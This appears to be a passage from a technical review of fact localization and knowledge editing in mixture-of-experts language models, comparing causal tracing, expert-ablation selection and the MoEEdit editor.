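An edit in early layers can change a fact that the model recalls in a late layer. The edit can alter the vector at the subject's name, and attention can later carry the result to the end of the prompt. If expert 69 in layer 44 strengthens whichever place name it receives, it would then strengthen "Milan" instead of "Virginia". Tracing the edited model might still select that expert, even though the edit did not change its weights.

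Gu and colleagues describe causal tracing as the first step of editing in general, but they report no tracing results for either of their models, so the layers MoEEdit edits aren't evidence of where those models recall facts.

### Frequent experts and rare ones

The two localization methods would probably select different experts even if they searched the same layers. Lu and colleagues consider only experts active on at least half of the discovery facts, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues exclude experts that rank highly on more than 5% of a dataset's questions. In their prehistory dataset, ranking highly on eight of the 150 questions is enough to exclude an expert.

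Tracing therefore can't select an expert that runs for only a few facts, and XICI can't select one that ranks highly on most questions. Because the methods use different criteria, their results don't conflict when they select different experts.

An overlap is still possible under the rules, because XICI's averages cover the whole sequence, not just the end of the prompt. An expert with a gate weight of 0.25 at one token out of 25, and zero elsewhere, would average 0.01, barely above the 0.008 of a typical expert. It might therefore not be excluded even if it ran at the end of every prompt. It would still have to receive more weight in the languages where the model answers correctly.

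The excluded generalist experts probably matter for recall too. In informal trials, Bandarkar and colleagues found that when they loosened the exclusion rule, removing a question's own experts did more damage, but so did removing another question's experts. This would be expected if the additional experts support many facts.

Neither kind is an obvious target for an editor. Expert 69 is active at the end of about nine in ten factual prompts, so rewordings would usually reach an edit there, but so would most unrelated questions. Protecting those questions would depend entirely on how their keys differ from the edited fact's key. XICI's experts are narrower, but it selects them because their gate weights vary between versions of a question. An edit in one of these experts could therefore be weakest in the languages where the router gives that expert little weight.

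### What a successful edit shows about location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behaviour is encoded. They adapted a method for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given location, so that a weak editing method couldn't make the location look worse than it was. In their example, the best edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded at that location.

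The GPT-J results lead to the same conclusion for facts. Nearly every fact could be edited at nearly every layer tested, so a successful edit shows only that changing a layer can control the answer, not that the layer stores the fact. To support a claim about where a fact is stored, researchers would at least have to show that comparable edits fail at other layers and that edits work better where localization is stronger.

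MoEEdit's high efficacy therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-30B-A3B stores its facts in layers 3 to 7, or in the experts that the edit changes most. Its success in those layers also doesn't undermine the tracing result for layer 44, because tracing tests where the model recalls a fact, while editing tests where changing the weights can change its answer.

No published experiment appears to have compared editing the experts that a localization method selected with editing other active experts. Lu and colleagues patched activations and Bandarkar and colleagues removed experts, but neither group changed any weights. MoEEdit edits all the experts active for a batch of facts, whatever their role in recall. Maksimov and colleagues knew of no editor developed for mixture-of-experts models before their own.
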